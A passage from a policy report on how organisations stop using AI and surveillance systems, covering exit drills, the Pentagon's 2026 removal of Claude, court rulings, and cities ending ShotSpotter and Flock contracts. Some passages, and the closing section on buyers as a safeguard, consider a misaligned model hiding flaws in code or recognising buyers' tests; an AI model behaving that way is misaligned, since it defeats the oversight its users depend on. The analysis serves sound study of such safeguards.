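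An exit drill tests all of these arrangements together. The buyer turns the system off for a day, sends the work to its fallback or to staff, and records what breaks. The buyer might find, for instance, that a payroll report depends on the model. In the example, the service is worth $1 million a month, so losing it completely for one working day costs about $48,000, and four drills a year would cost at most about $190,000. The standby system costs $600,000 a year, more than three times as much, and the buyer can't be sure it works without drills.

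A one-day drill will make stopping look easier than it is. For one day, staff can postpone difficult cases, work late, and tolerate a fallback that makes twice as many mistakes, but they can't do that for six months. A buyer could hold a longer drill in one office, perhaps for two weeks, to see whether the backlog grows. It shouldn't announce the date far in advance, or staff will use the model to finish their urgent work the day before.

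Drills also correct mistaken beliefs about how long it takes to replace a system. A manager who thinks it would take six months, when it would take two, will keep using the system even when suspicion is high enough that the office should stop. In the example with no other arrangements, that mistake raises the threshold for stopping from 8 percent to 12 percent.

### Has competition already made models easy to swap?

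Several companies sell AI models of similar ability, often through similar interfaces, and a developer can sometimes change models by editing a few lines of code. Some buyers may therefore think that AI has mostly escaped the lock-in problem of older software. OPM's staff had four AI tools to choose from. At HHS, the Food and Drug Administration began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini in 2026 after the government told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department, which said in October that only Claude would do, had already started to replace it in another tool.

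For chatbots, this argument is largely right. A person reads each answer, notices when the new model behaves differently, and rewrites the question. The main obstacle is people's dislike of changing tools, which a determined manager can overcome in a few weeks. A coding model can also speed up the move by rewriting connections to other software and adapting prompts.

The argument is weaker for systems that act without a person reading every output. A bank that changes the model behind its fraud checks has to test for errors that no customer will report, get approval from its risk managers, and perhaps run both models side by side for a month. Competition between developers doesn't shorten those steps much. It also doesn't bring back the staff who used to do the work, whom a buyer needs if it wants to stop using AI for a task altogether while it investigates.

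Buyers who can easily replace one AI system may even become overconfident about replacing others. An agency that changes chatbots every year without trouble could assume that it can leave any of its AI vendors, and so never rehearse doing without the AI agent that approves its payments.

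## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the US Defense Department began removing Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which ran on its classified networks and inside its main intelligence software. The removal took about seven months, even though the Pentagon had more money and engineers than almost any other buyer, a public order from the president, and rival vendors to turn to. Most of the civilian agencies known to have acted on the same order did so within about a week.

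### The dispute over two restrictions

Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on the government's classified networks. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...* that it got there through Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Most of what is known about the dispute that followed comes from Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

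That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also said that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it wanted one without these limits.

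The Pentagon argued that the government decides, within the law, how the military fights, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Fortune (2026) quoted him saying the restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

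Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the two restrictions. Still, a military buyer can reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier that rules out some lawful uses, and it would ordinarily do so by buying from another supplier.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it didn't, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat suggests that the Pentagon still badly wanted Claude.

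### From the order to the last system

President Trump posted the order on social media on the afternoon of 27 February. He directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. OMB's requirement that agencies stop using non-compliant AI exempts national security systems, so it did not apply here.

Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it wasn't helpful during that time. Anthropic later pointed out in court that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by demanding Claude for its own use while forbidding its contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights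 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer sent an internal memo that gave every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks. The ban also applied to contracts with defence companies. The memo allowed exemptions, but Lin's account doesn't describe them.

After a hundred days, the Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). The six-month deadline passed on 27 August, and the memo's 180-day deadline on 1 September. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5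 October, the BBC reported a statement that use had ended (Spanish version in BBC News Mundo, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). That was 220 days after the order and about five weeks past the deadlines.

Michael didn't say what he was counting. If 90 percent of the workloads had moved, the remaining 10 percent could easily have been the hardest to move or the most important.

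FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) noted reports that, while the Defense Department was removing Claude, its National Security Agency was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### Was Claude still running in Maven?

The best-known system that used Claude was the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to analyse intelligence. The news site Capital Brief cited Washington Post sources who said in March that Claude was still a key part of the US campaign in Iran. Maven was using large amounts of classified data to suggest and prioritise targets.

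Michael said on 10 September that all Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago". But sources told the BBC that Claude was still in use in Maven about a week before the October statement, which would be more than two weeks after Michael spoke.

Both accounts may be partly true. Michael described people using ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's model, on Maven, so Palantir had connected other models by then. It could have moved the main work to them and kept Claude for a few features or a few users. It's also possible that Michael was wrong or that the BBC's sources were out of date.

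A forgotten feature that still uses the old model is mostly an embarrassment if the buyer left over contract terms, but it is unacceptable if the buyer left because it thinks the model is dangerous, especially in software that suggests targets. The buyer could find out whether any such features remain by checking whether requests still reach the old model, or by shutting down the computers that run it and seeing what breaks. Either test would be much more reliable than an official's estimate of how much work has moved.

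### Why removal took seven months

The Pentagon could have switched off Claude much sooner. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic only supplied the model to the department or a main contractor and had no control over it afterwards. But the government gave itself six months, and the military was soon using Claude in a war. The Pentagon took 220 days to replace Claude while still using it, so that figure doesn't show how fast it could have stopped in an emergency or what it would have lost by doing so.

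The Pentagon's biggest obstacle was probably that it had no second model ready. Michael said it had been "solely reliant on one model", which he called a mistake regardless of the dispute. He reasoned that the leading model changes every month or so, and that soldiers would have been worse off if the Pentagon's only model had fallen behind. Relying on one model also makes it harder to stop using that model. If another model had already been running on its classified networks, the Pentagon could have begun moving work on 27 February instead of testing replacements in June.

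A replacement for classified work also has to pass extensive checks. Before the Pentagon uses a new Claude model, Pentagon staff and the cloud companies test its security. They also give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get clearance for classified projects. Its rivals presumably faced similar checks, though some may have completed part of the process before the dispute.

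Claude was also in several systems at once, which delayed its removal, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news report on the BBC's story. Some of those systems belonged to contractors that had built Claude into their own products. Trade associations told Lin's court that the government's actions had left "workflows thrown into disarray". Their members had no clear guidance on what to do about products that contained work done with Claude.

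That last problem is hard to solve, because removing a model doesn't remove what it produced. The Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for the Pentagon's national security systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The department said the Pentagon could forbid this, but the designation then before the court didn't. Such use hardly matters in a dispute over how the military may use Claude. But if the worry were that Claude hid flaws in its code, the Pentagon would have to find and check all the software Claude had helped to write, which would be harder than deleting the model.

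Mixed signals may have slowed the work further. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A programme manager who heard about those talks would have had good reason to delay an expensive migration for a few weeks. On 26 March, Lin suspended Hegseth's directive while the case went on, but she left the Pentagon free to change vendors, and it continued to do so.

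### What replaced Claude, and at what cost

The Pentagon now uses several models. Michael said that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending a decision he had helped to make, and he offered no test results. But his account is plausible, since a rival's newer model might well outperform the version of Claude it replaced.

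Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which a better model wouldn't have fixed: users couldn't build agents or connect a model to their email.

Neither Michael's reported remarks nor Lin's ruling included a figure for the cost of the migration. The $200 million agreement is little help in estimating it, because that was the most the Pentagon might pay Anthropic over two years, and much of the Pentagon's use of Claude came through other companies. The full cost would include the new vendors' fees, testing, the time staff spent rebuilding their work, and whatever contractors charged for changing their products.

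Contractors bore some of the cost. The trade associations said some of their members would have to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

Anthropic stood to lose much more. It estimated that if the measures stayed in place, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the government's actions. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave that little weight because she had suspended the measures by then. The suspension also makes it hard to know how much the full ban would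 have hurt Anthropic.

### Civilian agencies stopped in days and then came back

Trump gave most civilian agencies no phase-out period. The table uses records from Lin's case to show what nine of them did. The last column shows whether Lin later found that the agency had issued a final order that the law didn't authorise.

| Agency | First steps | Unauthorised final order? |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Suspended all Anthropic models on the AI platform it runs for other agencies, 27 February | Yes |
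| OPM | Blocked access, 27 February | Yes |
| State | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor | Yes |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model, 28 February | Yes |
| Treasury | Announced the end of all use on 2 March; Claude was unavailable by the end of the week | Yes |
| Energy | Its nuclear security agency paused work that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders | Yes |
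| Homeland Security | Told staff to set up firewall blocks | Yes |
| Health and Human Services | Said it would disable Claude; told staff on 2 March to look for dependencies and alternatives | No |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access on 3 March until it received further guidance | No |

These agencies could move fast partly because many were closing access to a general assistant, which staff can manage without for a while. They had also used Claude for less time and built less on it than the Pentagon had. HHS announced that it would disable Claude before asking what depended on it. That order works for a chatbot, but if a benefits payment had depended on Claude, HHS might not have found out until people missed their payments.

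Lin's injunction of 26 March ended the compulsory stop after less than four weeks. She didn't require any agency to take Claude back, but several agencies wanted Anthropic's products. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July, according to FedScoop. The Energy Department's top IT official said that "everybody wants" it. By mid-April, according to news reports that Lin cited, OMB had begun preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA was deploying it. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that in June agencies were pressing for new AI tools without guidance from the White House. By October, HHS was arguing that only Claude could meet its needs.

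The agencies had stopped using Claude because of an order, and most had no complaint about the product, so they had little reason not to resume once the order no longer bound them. Four weeks was too short to show whether they could have managed without Claude permanently, since staff can postpone work or use other tools for that long.

### How far a buyer's freedom goes

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. One covers the Pentagon's own national security systems, and Lin's court in San Francisco heard the challenge to the label under that law. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers federal purchasing more broadly, and challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

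Lin ruled on 27 August, exactly six months after the order. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", a passage that *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) also highlights. Anthropic hadn't asked her to make the Pentagon keep buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her final order left the Pentagon free to switch providers.

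Lin struck down the measures that reached beyond the Pentagon's own purchases: the designation under the first law, the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, and the agencies' orders to carry out Trump's directive. She found that the government had taken these steps to punish Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' unrelated business.

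She also thought the Pentagon could have removed Claude without a designation, by using its normal purchasing powers with Anthropic's help. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, also contrasted the designation with winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The Pentagon answered that its normal powers wouldn't cover cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor. This is a real difficulty, because the Pentagon got much of its access to Claude through other companies and couldn't end that use by cancelling its own agreement. But it could have told its contractors not to use Claude on its work, and the Justice Department's statements to the court suggest that the Pentagon knew this.

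The civilian agencies argued that they were only doing "internal IT housekeeping". Lin rejected this argument for the eight that had issued final orders, because they had said they were carrying out the president's directive. An agency that had dropped Claude after its own review would have been in a much stronger position. Five other agencies, including Veterans Affairs and HHS, won on this claim because the record showed only interim steps. Suspending Claude while awaiting guidance was therefore easier to defend than terminating its use, though Lin still found that these five had taken part in violating Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

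The D.C. Circuit was more favourable to the government. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, describing what was at stake for Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Contractors therefore still couldn't use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation.

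Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems closer to the term's ordinary meaning. Buyers can easily plan around limits that a supplier announces in advance, whereas a saboteur tries to avoid notice.

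Both courts would have let the Pentagon stop buying Claude. They disagreed about whether it could also use a security law to keep Anthropic out of other companies' defence work. That power matters a great deal to a defence secretary, because a designation under the law can remove a model from hundreds of contractors' work without the Pentagon having to renegotiate each contract. Most buyers have no such law to invoke, so the disagreement makes no difference to them.

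On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". After Lin's ruling, Weinger reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### Can a vendor reach into a deployed model?

Michael's four-page memo of 2 March contained the whole case for the first designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. If he had been right, the Pentagon would have had a second reason to stop using Claude quickly, because Anthropic could have cut off the service before the Pentagon was ready.

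Once the Pentagon installs a Claude model, Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Anthropic gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California detailed evidence of this, and the government didn't rebut it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it. Claude Gov includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't interfere with the answers. The two restrictions at the centre of the dispute existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

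The government changed its argument as the case went on. On 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk in new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it.

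ABC News reported that the D.C. Circuit's majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", which could cause important operations to fail. At the hearing in May, Katsas had called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

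The two opinions conflict less on this point than their outcomes suggest. Lin found that Anthropic can't access a copy of Claude that the Pentagon is running. The majority was reportedly concerned that the copy might stop working at a bad moment because of how Anthropic had trained it, which wouldn't require remote access. A milder version of this had already happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

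Testing can catch refusals like those, because staff can try the prompts they expect to use. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests its models this way and had given no evidence that the tests were inadequate. That was enough to decide the case, but it doesn't prove that testing would reveal a rare fault or one that appears only in conditions nobody tried.

The majority's worry is fair, but it also applies to ChatGPT and Grok. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Only the dispute over terms was specific to Anthropic, and the Pentagon could have ended it by changing vendors.

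Because the Pentagon ran its own copies of Claude, it could decide when to stop using them and when to accept an update, and its vendor couldn't cut it off in the middle of a war. A company that uses a hosted model has much less protection.

### Leaving over terms and leaving over danger

The Pentagon decided to stop using Claude because of Anthropic's contract terms. It had no evidence that Claude was misaligned, and three days before the order Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities". The Pentagon could tolerate using Claude in Maven for months while it tested replacements because it didn't really think Claude was working against it. Lin drew much the same conclusion from Michael's email of 4 March, which she found hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic as an unacceptable risk.

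If the Pentagon had instead suspected that Claude was giving subtly wrong advice about targets, the six months of continued use would have been the main danger. It would have had to choose between switching off part of its intelligence system during a war and relying on a model it distrusted. With no replacement ready, stopping at once would have been very disruptive, so the Pentagon would have needed to be fairly sure of the harm first. The events of 2026 don't show which option it would have chosen.

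The Pentagon would have needed more evidence to remove Claude over a hidden fault than over Anthropic's terms. Nobody had to investigate whether the terms contained the two restrictions, because Amodei had set them out in emails and defended them in public. Evidence of a hidden fault would have been open to dispute, and the officers who relied on Claude every day might have argued for keeping it.

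Finally, the Pentagon had alternatives in OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models could do much of the same work. Hegseth had told Amodei that none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had raised Anthropic's concerns. Changing vendors resolves a dispute over terms, but it fixes a fault in the model only if the replacement doesn't share it, and companies that train their models in similar ways may well produce similar faults. The Pentagon's new range of models would make it much easier to drop any one of them, but would help less if the Pentagon had reason to doubt all of them at once.

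## Cities that ended contracts for automated surveillance

Chicago and its suburb Evanston each stopped using an automated police system because officials objected to how it performed or to how other people used its data. Both systems do one narrow job, with Chicago's ShotSpotter listening for gunfire and Evanston's Flock Safety cameras reading licence plates. A city can manage without either, since residents can still phone the police and officers can still read plates themselves. Neither city had the Pentagon's problem of replacing a model built into intelligence work. Even so, Chicago took seven months to stop and paid a higher price for the extra time. In Evanston, the vendor took its cameras down and then put them back, and the city taped plastic over them.

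### What Chicago knew about ShotSpotter

ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking, uses microphones spread across a city. When they pick up a bang, software flags it and works out where it came from by comparing when and from what angle the sound reached each microphone. A SoundThinking employee then listens to the recording. If the employee thinks it was gunfire, the police receive an alert and send officers.

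*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) analysed 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent. They recorded no outcome for 8,346 alerts, and excluding those alerts raises the share to 10.9 percent. 2.1 percent of all alerts led directly to a documented stop of a person. The report also found that some officers had begun to treat people differently in areas with many alerts.

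At the city's basic fee of $7.6 million a year, each alert that led to evidence cost about $2,400, not counting the officers' time on the other 45,000. The 9.1 percent is a better measure of usefulness than of accuracy, because officers may find nothing after a correct alert if the person who fired the gun has driven off. It also doesn't measure how many alerts were set off by fireworks.

SoundThinking has long defended the system as one part of a wider approach to policing and stressed that it gets help to wounded people faster, according to WTTW News' *Chicago Taxpayers to Spend an Additional $4.2M*. The inspector general's count doesn't test that claim because it doesn't measure how quickly help arrived. Some research cited in the inspector general's report gives the company some support. In Washington, DC, residents phoned the police about only 12.4 percent of gunfire incidents, so sensors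 can detect many that nobody reports. Other studies cited there are less favourable. In St Louis, police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80 percent after the sensors were installed, but researchers could not attribute any significant fall in crime to them. A study of 68 large counties found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests.

In the months that New York City's auditors reviewed, 80 to 92 percent of ShotSpotter alerts were not confirmed as shootings, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*. The auditors also found that the contract had no penalty for false alarms, which gave the company a reason to report too many sounds rather than too few. A buyer could correct this by adding a limit on false alarms, but it would first have to agree with the vendor on how to tell a false alarm from a real shot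 that left no evidence.

Chicago's inspector general made no recommendations, but argued that if the police wanted to keep investing in technology such as ShotSpotter, the department "should be able to demonstrate the benefit" (WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts 'Rarely' Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime*). By then the city had already extended its contract. The police asked for an extension in November 2020, and the next month the city used its option to add two years, to August 2023. The contract still had eight months to run, so the city could have waited to decide until the report came out the following summer.

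### Seven more months, at a higher price

Brandon Johnson promised to end the contract when he ran for mayor in 2023. He called the system unreliable and blamed it for the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom an officer shot while responding to an alert. That June, after taking office, he carried out one more extension, which his predecessor had agreed to.

On 13 February 2024, the City of Chicago (2024) announced that it would not renew its contract for ShotSpotter, SoundThinking's gunshot detection system, and would decommission the system on 22 September. The contract expired three days after the announcement, and the city had not yet bought the seven months of service its plan required. SoundThinking told Fox News that the mayor had announced the plan without consulting the company. The two sides reached a deal only hours before the city would have lost access.

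SoundThinking was in a strong bargaining position. The mayor had publicly said that police would have the system through the summer, usually the most violent part of the year, and through the Democratic National Convention in August. The city had also used up its two-year option in 2020, so it needed the company to agree to a price.

The extension cost $8.6 million for about nine months. Of this, $4.2 million was new money and the rest was money the city had budgeted but not spent. WTTW News reported that the price per square mile rose 13 percent, from $65,000 to $73,500. But the old rate covered a full year, while $73,500 for each of the 117.5 square miles comes to $8.6 million, the full price of the nine months. The monthly price therefore seems to have risen by about 50 percent. The mayor said the system had never given the city a return on its investment.

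The extension ran until 22 November to allow a two-month transition, but the city turned the system off on the original date. If the cost is spread evenly, about $1.9 million of it covered the two months after the shutdown. A buyer that expects to need time to leave can avoid much of this cost by negotiating a short extension at the existing price when it first signs, while the vendor still wants the sale.

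Chicago shut off ShotSpotter 222 days after the announcement, almost exactly as long as the Pentagon took to remove Claude. But Chicago wasn't waiting for a replacement. The city said it would use the time to retrain staff, reorganise the police centres that handled the alerts, and assess other tools. WTTW News pointed out that the delay might also protect Mayor Brandon Johnson from criticism if crime surged over the summer. The city did not ask companies for ideas about other tools until the day it turned ShotSpotter off (City of Chicago, *Mayor Brandon Johnson Announces Request for Information (RFI) to Gather Recommendations*, 2024).

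While the city wound down ShotSpotter, it began a six-month trial of CrimeTracer, a police search engine from the same vendor, SoundThinking. It made no commitment to keep CrimeTracer.

It is hard to judge what the city lost, because police records of gunfire would probably fall after September 2024 even if people fired just as many shots, since the sensors no longer reported any. Residents may also need time to start calling the police about gunfire again. In St Louis, such calls fell by about 30 percent after the sensors went in, possibly because people assumed the police already knew. A fair study would need a measure independent of sensors and calls, such as how many people with gunshot wounds reach hospital and how soon.

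Chicago first tried gunshot detection in 2003 and gave it up as too expensive and ineffective, according to a news report that the inspector general cited. The police superintendent brought it back in 2012, saying it had improved dramatically.

### Who may stop a police system

Chicago's police superintendent, Larry Snelling, said publicly that he would not "back away" from his support for ShotSpotter. Chris Taliaferro, a former officer who chaired the council's police committee, told WBEZ (2024) that ending it would "hurt the city" by slowing officers' response. Most of the council voted in 2024 to keep the system, but Mayor Johnson held to his decision to end the contract.

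The mayor prevailed largely because the contract was about to expire. City officials said he could extend it without the council's approval, and he could end it by not signing another one. The council could vote to keep ShotSpotter, but the service could not continue without a signed contract. If the contract had had three years left, the mayor would have had to terminate it, and his opponents would have had more to dispute, including whether he had the authority and what the city would owe.

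The city council of New Bedford, Massachusetts, voted unanimously in August 2026 to ask that the city's 20 Flock cameras be removed or covered while officials worked out rules for them. The council could only ask, because the decision belonged to the police chief, whom the mayor appoints, according to GBH's *New Bedford City Council wants Flock cameras taken down* (2026). The chief had already suspended use of the cameras that month, after an officer was accused of using them to track a former partner. But the chief could lift the suspension at any time, which may be why the council wanted a measure that people could see.

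An official with no role in policing can also obstruct a contract renewal. New York's comptroller, Brad Lander, refused to register the police department's ShotSpotter renewal because it exceeded the three-year renewal the city had planned for and lacked required legal approvals. His office said the poor audit results were not a factor. A procedural objection like this is easier to defend than a judgement about the technology, but it can't be used against a bad system whose contract follows the rules.

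Before buying an automated surveillance system, a city could specify in writing who may suspend it, who may end the contract, and who must agree before use resumes. It makes sense to let any of several people suspend the system but require wider agreement to resume, because mistakenly suspending a narrow system does little harm. The police would probably object that one nervous official could switch off a tool in the middle of an investigation. Having suspensions expire quickly unless the council confirms them would address most of that concern.

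### Evanston turns off its cameras

Evanston's council voted unanimously for a five-year contract with Flock at $48,500 a year (WBBM Newsradio's *Evanston renews contract for License Plate Readers*). Flock's cameras photograph passing cars, and its software reads the plates and lets police search the records. A police commander told the council that the cameras were not used to investigate immigration status.

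That may well have been true of Evanston's own officers, but Flock lets agencies share data across a national network. In June 2025 a local newspaper, the Evanston RoundTable, reported that police in other states could search the network to help with immigration cases. On 25 August, the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, announced that an audit had found that Flock gave US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. A 2023 state law bars sharing such data with police investigating undocumented immigrants or out-of-state abortions (Axios, *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data*, 2025). Evanston could not have discovered the federal access by testing its cameras, because it did not affect how well they read plates.

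Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, blamed a communication error. He told Markoff, Tressel and Jones (2025, *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*) that some people at the company had known about a limited federal pilot and others hadn't. Flock paused its federal pilots and said it was adding safeguards. It later denied breaking the law.

The next day, Evanston deactivated all 19 cameras and gave Flock notice that the contract would end on 26 September, according to the city's *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (2025). For that last month, its police could still search data from other agencies' cameras, though the city no longer contributed any. This reduced the immediate loss for investigators, but it also meant that Evanston kept using Flock's network for another month. The city had already said that the audit's findings, combined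 with Flock's admission that it had lacked proper controls during the federal pilot, were "deeply troubling".

By 8 September Flock had taken down 15 of the 18 fixed cameras. By 23 September it had put them all back up, apparently without the city's permission. The city sent a cease-and-desist order, and its staff covered the cameras with black plastic and tape. Flock said the cameras "are not active and will be uninstalled", but didn't answer when the Evanston RoundTable asked why it had reinstalled them (*City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal*). Cambridge Day (2025) later described the episode as a "miscommunication".

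### Why the cameras outlast the contract

A city that ends its contract with Flock Safety can't cut off the cameras the way a customer of a hosted language model can revoke its access keys. Under Flock's *End-User License Agreement (Insight Omnia Co-Op)* (2025), a set of standard terms for cities that buy through a purchasing cooperative, Flock owns the equipment, which may include the pole and a solar panel, and can use a mobile phone company to carry the data. The city may therefore have no power or network cable to disconnect. The terms prohibit the city from removing, moving or tampering with the equipment. After the contract ends, Flock removes it within a "commercially reasonable" time, with no set number of days.

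Those terms also make it hard for a city to end its contract over an objection. They contain no general right to terminate for convenience. A customer can end the contract for a material breach on 30 days' notice unless Flock fixes the breach in that time, and Flock could argue that pausing a federal pilot fixes it. A city's surest way out is probably a clause that lets it leave on 30 days' notice, without penalty, if its council provides no money for the contract. Evanston's own contract may have differed, but its officials told residents they weren't sure whether they could deactivate or remove the cameras immediately, according to 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags*.

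Other cities had similar trouble:

- **Cambridge, Massachusetts**, took its 16 cameras offline in October 2025. In December officials discovered that Flock had since installed two more, which the company attributed to an old work order. The city had only paused the programme until then, and it responded by terminating the contract.
- **Verona, Wisconsin**, voted not to renew its contract for three cameras. Flock told the city not to remove them, and one of its employees wasn't sure that the company could disable them remotely (404 Media's *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment’*). A Flock work order listed the cameras for maintenance instead of removal. The city put rubbish bags over them.
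- **Grass Valley, California**, removed its cameras itself in 2026. Flock's automated maintenance system read the missing cameras as faulty and ordered replacements, according to CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*.

Flock's explanations are believable. Its sales and legal staff may know that a customer has left while its maintenance system still lists the cameras as equipment to maintain, and a company with customers in more than 4,000 communities will make such mistakes. It also had little to gain from reinstalling a few cameras in a city that was already angry with it. But an innocent cause doesn't help a city much if the cameras come back, as they did in Cambridge and Grass Valley without anyone telling either city first.

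The plastic covers worked well because anyone walking past could see whether they were still on. Without a cover, a city has to take the vendor's word that a camera has been deactivated, and Verona's mayor was certain that his city's cameras kept recording after the contract ended. Flock could perhaps call a cover tampering under its standard terms, but it would have little reason to object if the camera is switched off, as it says.

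To avoid needing covers, a city could negotiate the right to disconnect or cover the equipment at any time, a fixed deadline for removal, and written confirmation that the vendor has cancelled every open work order. A daily charge for each camera still in place after the deadline would give the vendor a reason to update its maintenance list. The same terms would suit a company whose AI vendor installs its own hardware or keeps remote access to the company's computers.

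More cities have been leaving Flock. Michigan Public (2026) counted at least 30 that had deactivated cameras or cancelled contracts between the start of 2025 and February 2026. By July, the American Civil Liberties Union put the number of contracts ended in a year at more than 55 (Curl, 2026), a little over 1 percent of the communities with Flock cameras. Flock's network still records Evanston residents when they drive through towns that kept their cameras.

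## Whether buyers can be a safeguard against a misaligned AI system

Evanston could turn off only its own cameras. Similarly, if one buyer dropped a misaligned AI model, the model would keep running for everyone else. Buyers can protect the public from such a model only if enough of them stop using it, or if the developer fixes it for fear that they will.

### The case for relying on buyers

A widely used model has many organisations watching it. Suppose 200 buyers use a model and each has a 2 percent chance of noticing a particular fault within a year. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one buyer notices is 98 percent. In practice they are not fully independent, because buyers run similar tests, and a model that recognises one test may recognise them all.

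Buyers also know their own work. A hospital pharmacist would spot a dose that makes no sense for a particular patient, which a developer's testers could easily miss.

Buyers can act without a new law. In September 2017, DHS's *BOD 17-01* ordered civilian federal agencies to remove security software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. The Commerce Department, acting as a regulator, didn't bar Kaspersky from selling such software to Americans until 2024, about seven years later.

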